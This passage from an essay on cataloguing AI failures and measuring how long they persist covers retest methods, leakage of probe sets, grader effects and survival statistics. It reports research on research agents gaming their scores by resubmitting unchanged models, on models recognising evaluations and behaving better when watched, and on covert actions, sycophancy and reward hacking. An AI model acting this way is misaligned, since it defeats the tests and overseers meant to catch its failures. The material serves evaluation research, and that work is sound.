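The terms were also far too lenient for judging whether a failure has been fixed. Suppose a model gets each of these scenes wrong in 80% of its images. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89% for each prompt, and its chance of passing three or more prompts, and so winning the bet, is about 99%. Those terms were reasonable for a bet about what AI could do, but a catalogue of failures has to record how often a model goes wrong, which means counting every attempt.

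### Waymo and the school buses

The second contested ending involved Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities. In the autumn of 2025, some of its cars illegally drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights on to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases in the school year that began in August. It said five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates meant to fix the problem.

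In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. A recall for a software defect is a formal notice with a remedy and does not require owners to bring cars in. Waymo had installed the remedy across its fleet by 17 November, but the district kept reporting violations, and its count passed 20. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents and hazards, opened its own inquiry.

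Using the recall's completion date as the fix date would close this record after about three months, but that date marks when Waymo delivered its remedy, not when the cars stopped passing buses. People using vulnerability databases could make the same mistake, because a patch's date is much easier to find than evidence that the patch works.

The update may have helped even though violations continued. The later violations may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, and the rate may have dropped. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Five violations in 500 encounters would be a rate of 1%, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations and could in principle also record the cars that stopped correctly. Without that count, the class belongs under "open" as of January 2026, since the known failure was still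 occurring in ordinary use.

### Ten failures repaired by automated researchers

If developers can automate repairs, lifetimes could become much shorter. Chen, Wen and Kirchner present evidence for this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and model usage cost roughly $4 an hour per agent.

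The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by working only on the easiest ones. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). The remaining failure rate also depends on the starting point. If a model behaves well in 60% of cases, closing 26% of the gap raises that to about 70%, and closing 96% raises it to about 98%. Even at 98%, the model would fail too often to pass a test with a 1% failure threshold.

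The study guarded against narrow repairs in several ways. The agents never saw the test questions, and they had no access to a further benchmark. The leading method improved results on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. It also had to preserve the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit that places a model in difficult simulated situations over several turns of conversation. Models treated with the selected methods did better than untreated ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find repairs that carried over to others, which shows why fixing a known example is poor evidence that the whole class is fixed.

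Some agents tried to get a better score without a better method. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result, which is the problem of repeated attempts described above. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

A separate trial, the closest to a commercial product, used an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The agent was optimising for this same audit, so the 65% is not an independent test result. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% of the gap, so full production training still left more than a quarter of it open by this measure.

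These results are not validated fixes, mostly because nobody used the repaired models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in deployment. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would normally do before release. The result on larger models does not answer this question, because the researchers applied the method afresh to each one. It shows that the method also works on larger models, but anyone keeping a catalogue needs to know whether a repaired model's successor stays repaired.

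In the catalogue, the ten results would count as evidence that particular research models improved on unseen variants, but they would not change the status of any class in a released system. For a status to change, a developer would first need to use one of the methods in a product. Outsiders could then test the product with fresh items, and the developer could publish the failure rate in random samples of real use from before and after the change. A further test on the next generation would show whether the repair had lasted.

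### Models that recognise a test

All test results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in use as it does under test. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make a failure look fixed if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure may understate the model's awareness, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

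For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

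By 2026, some researchers were rejecting repairs that made a model more aware of evaluation. In their trial on Opus 4.8 and their work on larger open-weight models, Chen and colleagues discarded any training method that significantly increased this awareness, however good the model's safety score. They also discarded methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Both effects can improve a safety score without improving the model.

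A fix criterion can be much weaker than it looks if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test items and always behaves well on those. Then only 60 of 300 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there is 5% instead of 1%. Nobody knows this percentage precisely for a real model, so a catalogue cannot simply apply the correction. It can record how often the model mentioned a test, give more weight to items copied from real use, and ask for failure rates from deployment if developers will supply them. The concern is greatest for sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, where a model can often tell which behaviour the tester wants to see. It is slight for letter counting, because knowing that a question is a test does not help a model count.

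### Six statuses and a rule for relapse

RAND sorted its exploits into seven statuses, several of which describe how a flaw became public. Six are enough for a catalogue of AI failures. The rules below assume that the compilers have set a threshold for the failure rate in advance, lower for dangerous failures than for trivial ones. The rules apply to each developer separately, and a class counts as fixed overall only when it is fixed for every developer the catalogue follows.

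| Status | Rule |
|---|---|
| Open | The current model shows the failure, and there is no good evidence that its rate has fallen |
| Reduced | The rate has fallen by more than chance would explain, but the test cannot place it below the threshold |
| Fixed | On unseen variants, the 95% upper bound is at or below the threshold, and a second test on fresh items agrees |
| Relapsed | A later model fails clearly more often than the threshold after the class had counted as fixed |
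| Obsolete | The failure can no longer arise, because the developer has withdrawn the system or changed what it does |
| Unknown | Nobody has adequately tested the current model |

An invented failure class with a threshold of 1% shows how a class's status changes. Testers discover it in January 2024, when the developer's model fails 30 of 300 trials, so the class is open. A year later, a new model fails 9 of 300, and the class is reduced. In September 2025, the next model passes two separate sets of 300 trials. The class counts as fixed from the day of the first set, which gives it a lifetime of 20 months. In March 2026, that model's successor fails 8 of 300, and the class has relapsed.

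One failure after a fix should not count as a relapse. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well under the threshold, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seven or more failures would be only about 3%, so seven is a sensible trigger for declaring a relapse. If there are between one and six failures, testers should leave the status unchanged and run more trials.

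After a relapse, the catalogue should keep the earlier fix date and the 20-month lifetime, start a second open period in March 2026, and report both the time to the first fix and the total time open. Deleting the first fix would hide that the developer once had a working repair, and ignoring the relapse would make repairs look more durable than they are.

Before recording a relapse, testers should run the new items on the model that originally passed, if it is still available. If that model fails them too, the failure never went away and the first probe set was too narrow. The compilers should then withdraw the fix date and log the reason. This would apply to a record that someone closed because a model passed on "strawberry" and reopened because a later model failed on "cranberry".

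"Obsolete" covers the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew without repairing. Lifetime estimates need to treat such records separately, because counting a withdrawal as a repair would make developers appear to fix failures faster than they do. The status should default to "unknown" whenever a developer releases a new generation of models. The last result stays in the record with its date and the name of the model tested, but the new model's status remains unknown until someone reruns the test on it.

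## Retesting old failures on new models

Running a few hundred old questions on a new model is easy, but comparing the results with earlier ones is harder, because a change in the questions, the settings or the grader can make a failure look fixed when it isn't.

### Running one test on every generation

A retest that allows fair comparison has five steps.

1. **Freeze the probe set.** Testers write the items from the membership rule and give the file a version number. They also publish its hash, a short code computed from the contents, so that anyone can later check that nobody has edited it.
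2. **Hold back variants.** They write a second set at the same time and by the same rule, and keep it private.
3. **Fix the conditions.** These include the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools, and the reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may produce while working out an answer.
4. **Run every generation again.** The old models answer alongside the new one, instead of contributing scores from a test that someone ran years ago.
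5. **Store every answer and report rates with intervals.** Stored answers allow a later tester to grade everything again.

The third step requires choosing test settings, because no single setting suits all generations of models. GPT-4 had no reasoning budget to set, and many users of a current chatbot get web search whether or not they ask for it. Testers can run each model twice, once under conditions that all the models share, to see whether the model itself has changed, and once as its developer ships it, to see what users encounter. For the reversal curse, the two runs could well give opposite results, because a web search can put the missing fact into the prompt.

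Using the same items on both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an old model fails 30 of 300 items and its successor fails 12. The rates are 10% (95% interval 7.1% to 13.9%) and 4% (2.3% to 6.9%). If the two models had answered different items, the fall of 6 points would have an interval of 1.9 to 10.1 points. With the same items, testers can count the ones on which the outcome changed. Let b be the number that only the old model fails, c the number that only the new model fails, and n the total:

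fall in failure rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If both models fail the same 10 items, then b is 20 and c is 2, and the interval narrows to 3.0–9.0 points. The two items counted in c are ones that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They would not show up in an overall rate, and they may be the first sign of a different failure.

Testers should choose test items without looking at which ones a model has failed. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts half the time, at random. Someone runs each prompt once and keeps the 500 or so that the model failed as the probe set. If the same model answers those prompts again, it will fail only about 250, so half the failures will seem to have been fixed. Any retest that uses a list of known failures has this problem unless testers also rerun the old model on that list.

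### How probes leak into training data

A published probe can reach a developer's training data in several ways, even if no one intends to cheat. The developer may scrape a public website that hosts the file, or papers and news stories may quote the items. Users may also type a famous question into the chatbot, and the developer may then train on the conversation. Testing a closed model also exposes the items to its developer, because the model runs on the developer's computers.

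Testers can use held-back variants to check whether a new model's improvement extends beyond the public items, provided that they also run the old model on the variants. Suppose an old model fails 20% of the public items and 22% of the private ones, while its successor fails 2% and 15%. The failure rate fell by 18 points on the public items but only 7 on the private ones. The 11-point difference comes from leaks of the public items or from training aimed narrowly at them. Without the old model's scores on the private items, a tester could not rule out that those items were harder.

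A private test item loses its value once testers send it to a developer's servers, so they need a supply of unused items. If they write 1,500 variants at the start, they can use 300 for each of five model generations and publish each batch after use.

Software can now write many of these variants. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes questions for another. One of its two modes makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a quantity. The system runs code or searches the web to find the correct answer, which guards against counting a faulty question as a model failure. Questions cost less than ten cents each on average for all five starting benchmarks, so 300 variants would cost less than $30.

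But the system searches for questions that its target gets wrong. If testers ran that search on the old model and then gave both models the questions it found, the old model would look too weak and the improvement would look larger than it is. For a retest, they should use only the part of the system that rewrites questions, and keep every valid variant whether or not a model fails it.

Huang and colleagues also trained two models on failures the system had found. Scores on error-prone questions rose most with about 150 to 200 examples, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. This is encouraging for repair, but it also means a modest number of leaked items might change a catalogue's result. A model trained on leaked items could pass close variants of them and still have the broader failure, so some of the private set should test the same failure in a different format, such as a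 long conversation instead of a single question.

### When a new grader looks like a fix

Testers usually have a language model grade the answers, since people cannot read thousands of them for every release. A grader misses some failures and flags some good answers. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the grader catches and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

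Suppose two generations of a model both fail 10% of the time. Testers grade the first with a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, so they measure a failure rate of 10.8%. They grade the second with a different grader, which catches 50% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, so they measure 5.9%, and the failure rate appears to have nearly halved.

The effect can be much larger in practice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, they found failures in 29,640 of 168,563 conversations (18%). In the revised version, they found failures in 62,557 of 100,000 (63%), although WildChat's conversations had not changed.

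The main difference was the grading. The first version relied on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Potts and Sudhof had tuned to leave out doubtful cases, and it counted only conversations in which the user's goal went unmet. In the later method, three models tag each conversation with signs of good or bad quality, such as a factual error or a repeated request. Claude Opus 4.6 then decides from these signs whether anything failed. The samples also differed, but hardly enough to explain a rate more than three times as high. Someone who took 18% as the result for one generation of models and 63% as the result for the next would wrongly conclude that failures had become far more common.

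Grading results depend on what the graders are given as well as on which graders are used. When graders worked only from the list of signs, their verdicts on whether and how a conversation had failed agreed with a kappa of 0.84. When they read the conversation without the list, kappa fell to 0.62. For failures in which the user gives up without complaint, it fell from 0.81 to 0.16.

Keeping the grader the same avoids this problem, but the grader may overlook the subtler mistakes of a model as capable as itself. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge in their first version that their grader may have worked well partly because it was much more capable than GPT-4, whose answers it was checking. If the grader overlooks a larger share of mistakes as the tested models improve, s in the formula falls, so the measured rate falls faster than the true one.

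Testers can limit both problems by having people label a few hundred stored answers from each generation. Comparing these labels with the grader's gives s and f for that generation, and the true rate is approximately (measured rate − f) / (s − f). When a grader has to be replaced, the new one should grade all the old answers too. The catalogue can then publish both series and treat any jump on the day of the switch as an effect of grading.

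### Two thousand old prompts on four newer models

The revised study by Potts and Sudhof is the closest thing so far to a retest of ordinary use. In 79% of the failures among its 100,000 conversations, the user gave no sign of noticing anything wrong. A common type is the *confidence trap*, in which the model states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Another is the *drift*, in which the model gradually shifts to answering a different question from the one the user asked.

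The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of them had only one request and one answer, so the user had no opportunity to object. In conversations with several turns, 50% of failures went unnoticed, which is still a serious problem for any catalogue that dates a fix by the absence of complaints.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-turn prompts to four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases. Each newer model failed in under 10%, with a similar mix of failure types. The individual rates appear only in a chart, so someone compiling a catalogue can record "under 10%" for each model but can't rank the four from the printed figures.

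The fall is too large to be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts, the margin of error is about two percentage points for the original rate and little more than one for the newer ones. The original rate of 41.7% also shows that the sample included prompts ChatGPT had handled well, so the improvement is not merely the result of picking out failures and retrying them.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Opus 4.6 was both a grader and one of the models tested, and the other models tested were much closer to its level than the old ChatGPT models were. WildChat has also been public since 2024, so the newer models may have trained on some of these prompts. Both problems would make the newer models look better than they are. But some prompts are probably too vague for any model to answer well, which would keep the measured failure rate above zero even for a perfect model.

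The finding that the mix of failure types stayed similar is less precise than the finding that the failure rate fell. A rate under 10% means fewer than 200 failures per model, or an average of fewer than 25 for each of the study's eight types. A rare type could disappear, or double its share, without changing the overall mix much. If the mix had stayed exactly the same, every type would have become at least 76% less frequent, and each would move from "open" to "reduced" in a catalogue. The replay doesn't show that any type has reached "fixed".

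These results can be compared with a forecast in the first version of the paper, which the revised version replaced with the replay. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 read a sample of 1,044 failures and judge whether the behaviour behind each would persist in a much more capable model. It answered "probably" for 90% and "definitely" for 4%. Its reason was that most failures came from how the model dealt with the user rather than from a lack of ability. In 79% of the sample, for example, the model had produced an answer when it should have asked what the user meant.

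If 94% of the original failures had recurred, the newer models would have failed on about 39% of the prompts, but they failed on fewer than 10%. The forecast concerned kinds of behaviour, not particular prompts, and the similar mix of failures suggests that the kinds did persist. But the forecast did not accurately predict how often they would occur. Potts and Sudhof had warned that it answered a hypothetical question and rested on one model's opinion. A catalogue should not treat a language model's judgement that a failure is structural as a substitute for retesting it.

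In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) applied the same failure labels to about 27,000 WildChat conversations, 1,000 from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. The mix of failure types again resembled that of the older sample, although the first six months of data came from that sample.

Failure rates in such records are harder to interpret, because users change along with the models. Two sources of unusual traffic made up 22% of the conversations: a recipe for writing image prompts that spread widely in 2023, and what seems to have been an automated agent in a gaming chat group in 2025. Excluding these, failures occurred in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled, who set easier tasks. A service's failure rate could therefore fall because it attracted more beginners,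 even if its models did not improve. Replaying fixed prompts removes this effect but cannot reveal failures that arise from new kinds of use, so a catalogue also needs current conversations to find failure classes before it can use fixed prompts to measure how long they last.

### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

The eleven winning tasks of the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), form something close to an inception cohort. In the Memo Trap task, the model is told to write a well-known saying with an altered ending, but larger models are more likely to write the familiar ending. In the Hindsight Neglect task, the model must decide whether a bet was worth taking when it was made, but larger models tend to judge by whether the bet paid off.

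In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) reran all eleven original tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with five times as much computing power as any model tested originally.

| Result when Wei and colleagues included larger models | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Performance still worsened with size | 4 |
| Performance worsened, then improved again (U-shaped) | 6 |
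| Performance improved with size | 1 |

Four of the eleven tasks (36%) kept their original trend, though with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from 11% to 69%. Giving the models a worked example or asking them to reason step by step weakened the harmful trends further.

A failure can persist even when results across model sizes are U-shaped. If a small model scores 60%, a medium one 30% and a large one 45%, the trend has turned, but the large model still does worse than the small one. The contest defined its failures by a trend across model sizes, but a catalogue needs a failure rate for each model, so anyone converting the eleven tasks into records would have to go back to the accuracy figures and set a threshold for failure.

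The dates also make these lifetimes awkward to calculate. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and the contest opened in June. Seven of the eleven trends failed to hold in PaLM, which existed before anyone had submitted the tasks. The organisers could not have known this, because PaLM was not available to the public. A catalogue that counted the reversal of a trend as a fix would give those tasks negative lifetimes. The comparison also crosses from one developer's models to another's, so it cannot show when any single developer solved the problem.

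Later evidence covers fewer of the eleven tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. No one seems to have published a retest of all eleven on 2026 models, so a catalogue should list their current status as unknown. Because the tasks have been public for almost four years, a retest would need new variants of each.

### An old weakness in a reasoning model

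McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models keep certain weaknesses because they learn by predicting the next word. If so, a model should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. One test used a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one.

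The same researchers repeated their tests in October 2024 on OpenAI's o1-preview, which was further trained to work through problems before answering. They reported the results in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* The new model did much better in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of a list of words. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

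Whether this counts as progress towards a fix depends on the membership rule. If the class consists of wrongly decoded messages, it is "reduced", because the failure rate fell from 49% with GPT-4 to 8% with o1-preview on likely sentences, and from 87% to 53% on unlikely ones. If the class is the influence of likelihood on accuracy, it remains open, because GPT-4 was about 1.8 times as likely to fail on an unlikely sentence as on a likely one, and o1-preview was about 6.6 times as likely.

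In the retest, o1-preview also used more reasoning text when the answer was unlikely. A weakness can therefore persist as extra reasoning after the errors have become rare, and limiting the reasoning might bring the errors back, which is a practical reason to record the reasoning budget. If a model passes with an unlimited budget but fails with a small one, the failure class is not fixed for users of a cheaper service that limits reasoning.

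Because McCoy and colleagues ran both tests, they could keep the materials and the hypothesis the same, which is rare in retests. But they tested only one reasoning model, and several generations of models have followed it. Their result shows that the failure had not been completely fixed by October 2024, but not whether or when it was fixed later.

### Searching each generation afresh

A frozen probe set can find only the failure it was written for. Huang and colleagues instead had their system search for new failures in successive models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. GPT-5.2 described what had gone wrong in each failure. Software then converted each question and its description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures had similar numbers, and grouped the failures whose numbers were close.

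In both families, older models' failures were spread widely, while newer models' failures formed fewer, tighter clusters. Some clusters persisted from one version to the next, though their details changed. Others were isolated in advanced models and concerned specialised topics, such as hyperfine splitting, a small shift in the energy levels of atoms. Huang and colleagues conclude that weaknesses become confined to narrow fields as models improve.

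That conclusion is plausible, but the search method could produce part of the pattern. The system generates questions until it has used its budget or found a set number of failures. If a new model answers ordinary questions correctly, the system has to ask obscure ones to find failures, so the failures it collects will become more specialised. Each model also received different questions, so the number of clusters cannot be used as a failure rate.

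The clusters are also incomplete. In tests on five models, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no cluster. A small class could be missing from one generation's clusters only because its members were too scattered for the software to group, and its record would be closed too early if this were mistaken for a fix. Two clusters that seem to show the same class in successive generations may share a subject, such as nuclear physics, but not a cause.

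This kind of search is most useful for enrolment because it can find failures that nobody has reported, including ones too dull for anyone to write a paper about. Testers can then write a membership rule for a cluster, freeze a set of questions and run them on every available model generation. This would show whether a cluster that seems to have been inherited really was.

### One completed record: sycophancy

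The entries below apply these rules to the failure class with the most material in the earlier sections, and they cover only OpenAI's models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Membership rule | The model endorses a claim or plan that it rejects when the same request comes without the user's opinion |
| Earliest defensible discovery date | December 2022 |
| Latest defensible discovery date | October 2023 |
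| Time since discovery, October 2026 | 36 to 46 months |
| Fix date | None |
| Child record: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Obsolete, because OpenAI withdrew it |
| Child record: sycophancy caused by stored memories | Open when last tested |
| Status of the parent class | Reduced in GPT-5; unknown in GPT-6 |

The earlier discovery date comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), which found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated view back to them. A compiler who wanted evidence from several developers' products could instead use the date of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found the behaviour in five chatbots, including GPT-4, across four kinds of writing task. The headline lifetime should start from the earlier date, since the standard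 for discovery dates requires only one published demonstration.

The results by generation are much thinner. "None" means that the record contains no comparable measurement.

| Probe set or measurement | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Failure present | None | None | None |
| SycEval | None | 56.7% of cases | None | None |
| OpenAI's own test | None | 14.5% | 5.2% | None |
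| OpenAI's measurement in use | None | Baseline | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | None |
| PersistBench | None | None | GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of 18 models; the median was 97% | None |

Thirteen of the twenty cells are empty. Only two rows allow a comparison between generations, and both compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 using data from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The *GPT-5 System Card* gives no intervals, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Still, the two measurements support each other, because one used fixed prompts and the other real conversations. On this evidence, the failure became substantially rarer. A rate of 5.2% is well above a 1% threshold, so the class counts as reduced and not fixed.

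The percentages in different rows measure different things. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models changed their answers when challenged. Its 56.7% for ChatGPT includes cases in which the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one, which is hardly a failure. Across the three models tested, the model switched to a wrong answer in only 14.7% of cases.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concerns a newer product feature, the notes that a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations. It pairs each of 200 questions that deserve an objective answer with notes that include the user's beliefs or personal attributes. A pair might concern the user's profession, politics, identity, culture, health or finances. Each model answered every question three times, and a grading model scored how far the notes had distorted the answer on a scale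 from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure.

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search that favoured samples on which three models failed, then checked the best ones on three further models. They wanted a test that would remain difficult for later systems, and the result is close to a collection of worst cases, so the median failure rate of 97% doesn't estimate how often this happens to users. The rate does show that the child class was open in nearly every model they tested. To confirm that each sample also meets the parent class's membership rule, a tester would need to run the question without the stored notes and see whether the answer changes.

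The benchmark includes a control that other probe sets could copy. A developer could reduce sycophancy by having the model ignore its notes altogether, so the benchmark contains another 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the control questions. Success on one part of the benchmark was only weakly related to success on the other.

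Outside testers could fill the GPT-6 column without waiting for OpenAI, because the 200 PersistBench samples are public. If a model passed all 200, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 1.5%. Since GPT-6 may have trained on the public samples, the testers would also need a private set written by the same rule. They would need to run both sets on GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 at the same time, with the same grader.

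## Estimating lifetimes when many failures are still open

The sycophancy record has no fix date after at least three years, and many records in a young catalogue will also lack one. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Bergal used for conjectures, can include these censored records. The calculation for a catalogue of ten classes is short enough to show by hand.

### A survival curve for ten classes

Suppose a catalogue contains ten failure classes, each added when it was discovered. Developers fixed five of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years. The other five are still open 1.5, 2.5, 4, 6 and 8 years after discovery.

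The fixed classes have a median lifetime of 2 years. Treating the open classes as if they ended today raises the median to 2.75 years. Both figures are too low because the open classes are still open. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 cases with a true median of 25, about 31% of them censored. Leaving out the censored cases gave a median of 22.06, while the Kaplan-Meier method, which uses them, gave 25.09.

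Kaplan-Meier estimates the survival curve by going through the ages at which fixes occurred. At each of these ages, let n be the number of classes still open and under observation just before the fix, and d the number fixed. Then

share still open = previous share × (1 − d/n)

| Age (years) | Open and observed just before (n) | Fixed (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
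| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.37 |

The class that has been open for 1.5 years so far counts in the first row but not in the second, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be open at 2 years. The curve stays level between fixes and first drops below one half at 5 years, so the median lifetime is 5 years, compared with 2 years for the fixed classes alone.

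Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) write in *Survival Analysis Part I* that multiplying the shares is valid if events occur independently. That is doubtful for AI failures, because one new model can fix several classes on the same day. The curve may still describe what happened fairly well, but the usual confidence intervals will be too narrow.

The intervals are already wide. By one standard method, the 95% interval for the share still open at five years runs from 6% to 69%. The curve's last step depends on only three classes. If the one fixed at five years had stayed open, the curve would have levelled off at 0.55 and there would be no median to report. Clark and colleagues note that intervals are often wide at the end of a curve and suggest that stopping the plot early may be sensible. A catalogue should print, below the curve, the number of classes still under observation, so readers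 can see where the curve becomes unreliable.

The curve also never reaches zero, so it cannot give an ordinary mean. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) had a similar problem because some of the AI agents it tested never ended their task, although they could do so at any of 20 steps. It reports the *restricted mean survival time*, the area under the curve up to a chosen limit. For the ten classes and a limit of eight years, this is 1 + 0.80 + 0.69 + (2 × 0.55) + (3 × 0.37), or about 4.7 years. This means that a class is open for an average of about 4.7 of the first eight years after its discovery.

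### What a constant hazard assumes

Estimating the full mean requires an assumption about the years beyond the data. The simplest is a constant hazard, which RAND's analysts assumed for the exploits they studied. The estimated hazard is the number of fixes divided by the total time that classes were open and under observation. The fixed classes contribute 12 years and the open ones 22, so five fixes give a hazard of 5/34, or 0.147 fixes per class-year. The mean lifetime is the reciprocal, 34/5, or 6.8 years. About 2.1 of those years come from the part of the curve beyond age eight, where the catalogue has no observations.

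With only five fixes, chance could easily have produced more or fewer. If the true hazard led to 1.6 fixes on average in 34 class-years, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing five or more. If it led to 11.7, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing five or fewer. Dividing 34 by 11.7 and by 1.6 gives a 95% interval for the mean lifetime of about 2.9 to 21 years. A catalogue ten times as large, with 50 fixes in 340 class-years, would narrow the interval to 5.2 to 9.2 years. Precision depends on the number of fixes, so adding classes that stay open does little to improve it.

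Under a constant hazard, a class that has been open for eight years is as likely to be fixed in the next year as one discovered yesterday. Other patterns are common. Clark and colleagues give healthy people as an example of a constant hazard of death, leukaemia patients of a rising one, and people recovering from surgery of a falling one. In their data on 825 women with ovarian cancer, about a third died within a year of diagnosis, and the risk was lower after that.

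Software flaws don't seem to have a constant hazard either. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer et al., 2025) studied security flaws in Maven, a large collection of shared Java code. Flaws in a package's own code took a mean of 215 days to fix but a median of 65. A constant hazard with the same mean would give a median of 149 days. Across all the flaws studied, including those inherited from other packages, the paper rejected the constant-hazard model in favor of one that allows a longer tail.

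The hazard can fall with age even when each failure stays equally hard to fix. Suppose testers discover 1,000 classes, half easy to fix and half hard. Each year, developers fix 50% of the remaining easy classes and 10% of the remaining hard ones.

| Year after discovery | Easy classes open at start | Hard classes open at start | Fixed during the year | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 30% |
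| 2 | 250 | 450 | 170 | 24% |
| 3 | 125 | 405 | 103 | 19% |

By the start of the tenth year, about 195 classes remain and all but one are hard, so the share fixed that year is close to 10%. Someone who could not tell easy classes from hard ones would see the hazard fall to a third of its starting value. Statisticians call such unmeasured differences *frailty*. They can include frailty in a model, but Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part IV*, caution that this requires precise knowledge of how frailty varies, which is generally unavailable.

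The ten classes look like a mixture of this kind. Four were fixed in the 23 class-years that fell within three years of discovery, a rate of 0.17 per class-year, and one was fixed in the 11 class-years after that, a rate of 0.09. But even if the hazard were constant, at least four of the five fixes would fall in the first three years about half the time. These data therefore cannot distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one, and the choice between them greatly affects the estimate of when the eight-year-old class will be fixed.

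### When the fix came between two tests

The example so far assumes exact fix dates. In practice, a tester who sees a model pass for the first time knows only that the fix came between the last failed test and the first pass. Such a record is *interval censored*. The same happens in medicine, where a doctor who finds a cancer recurrence three months after surgery doesn't know when in those three months it began.

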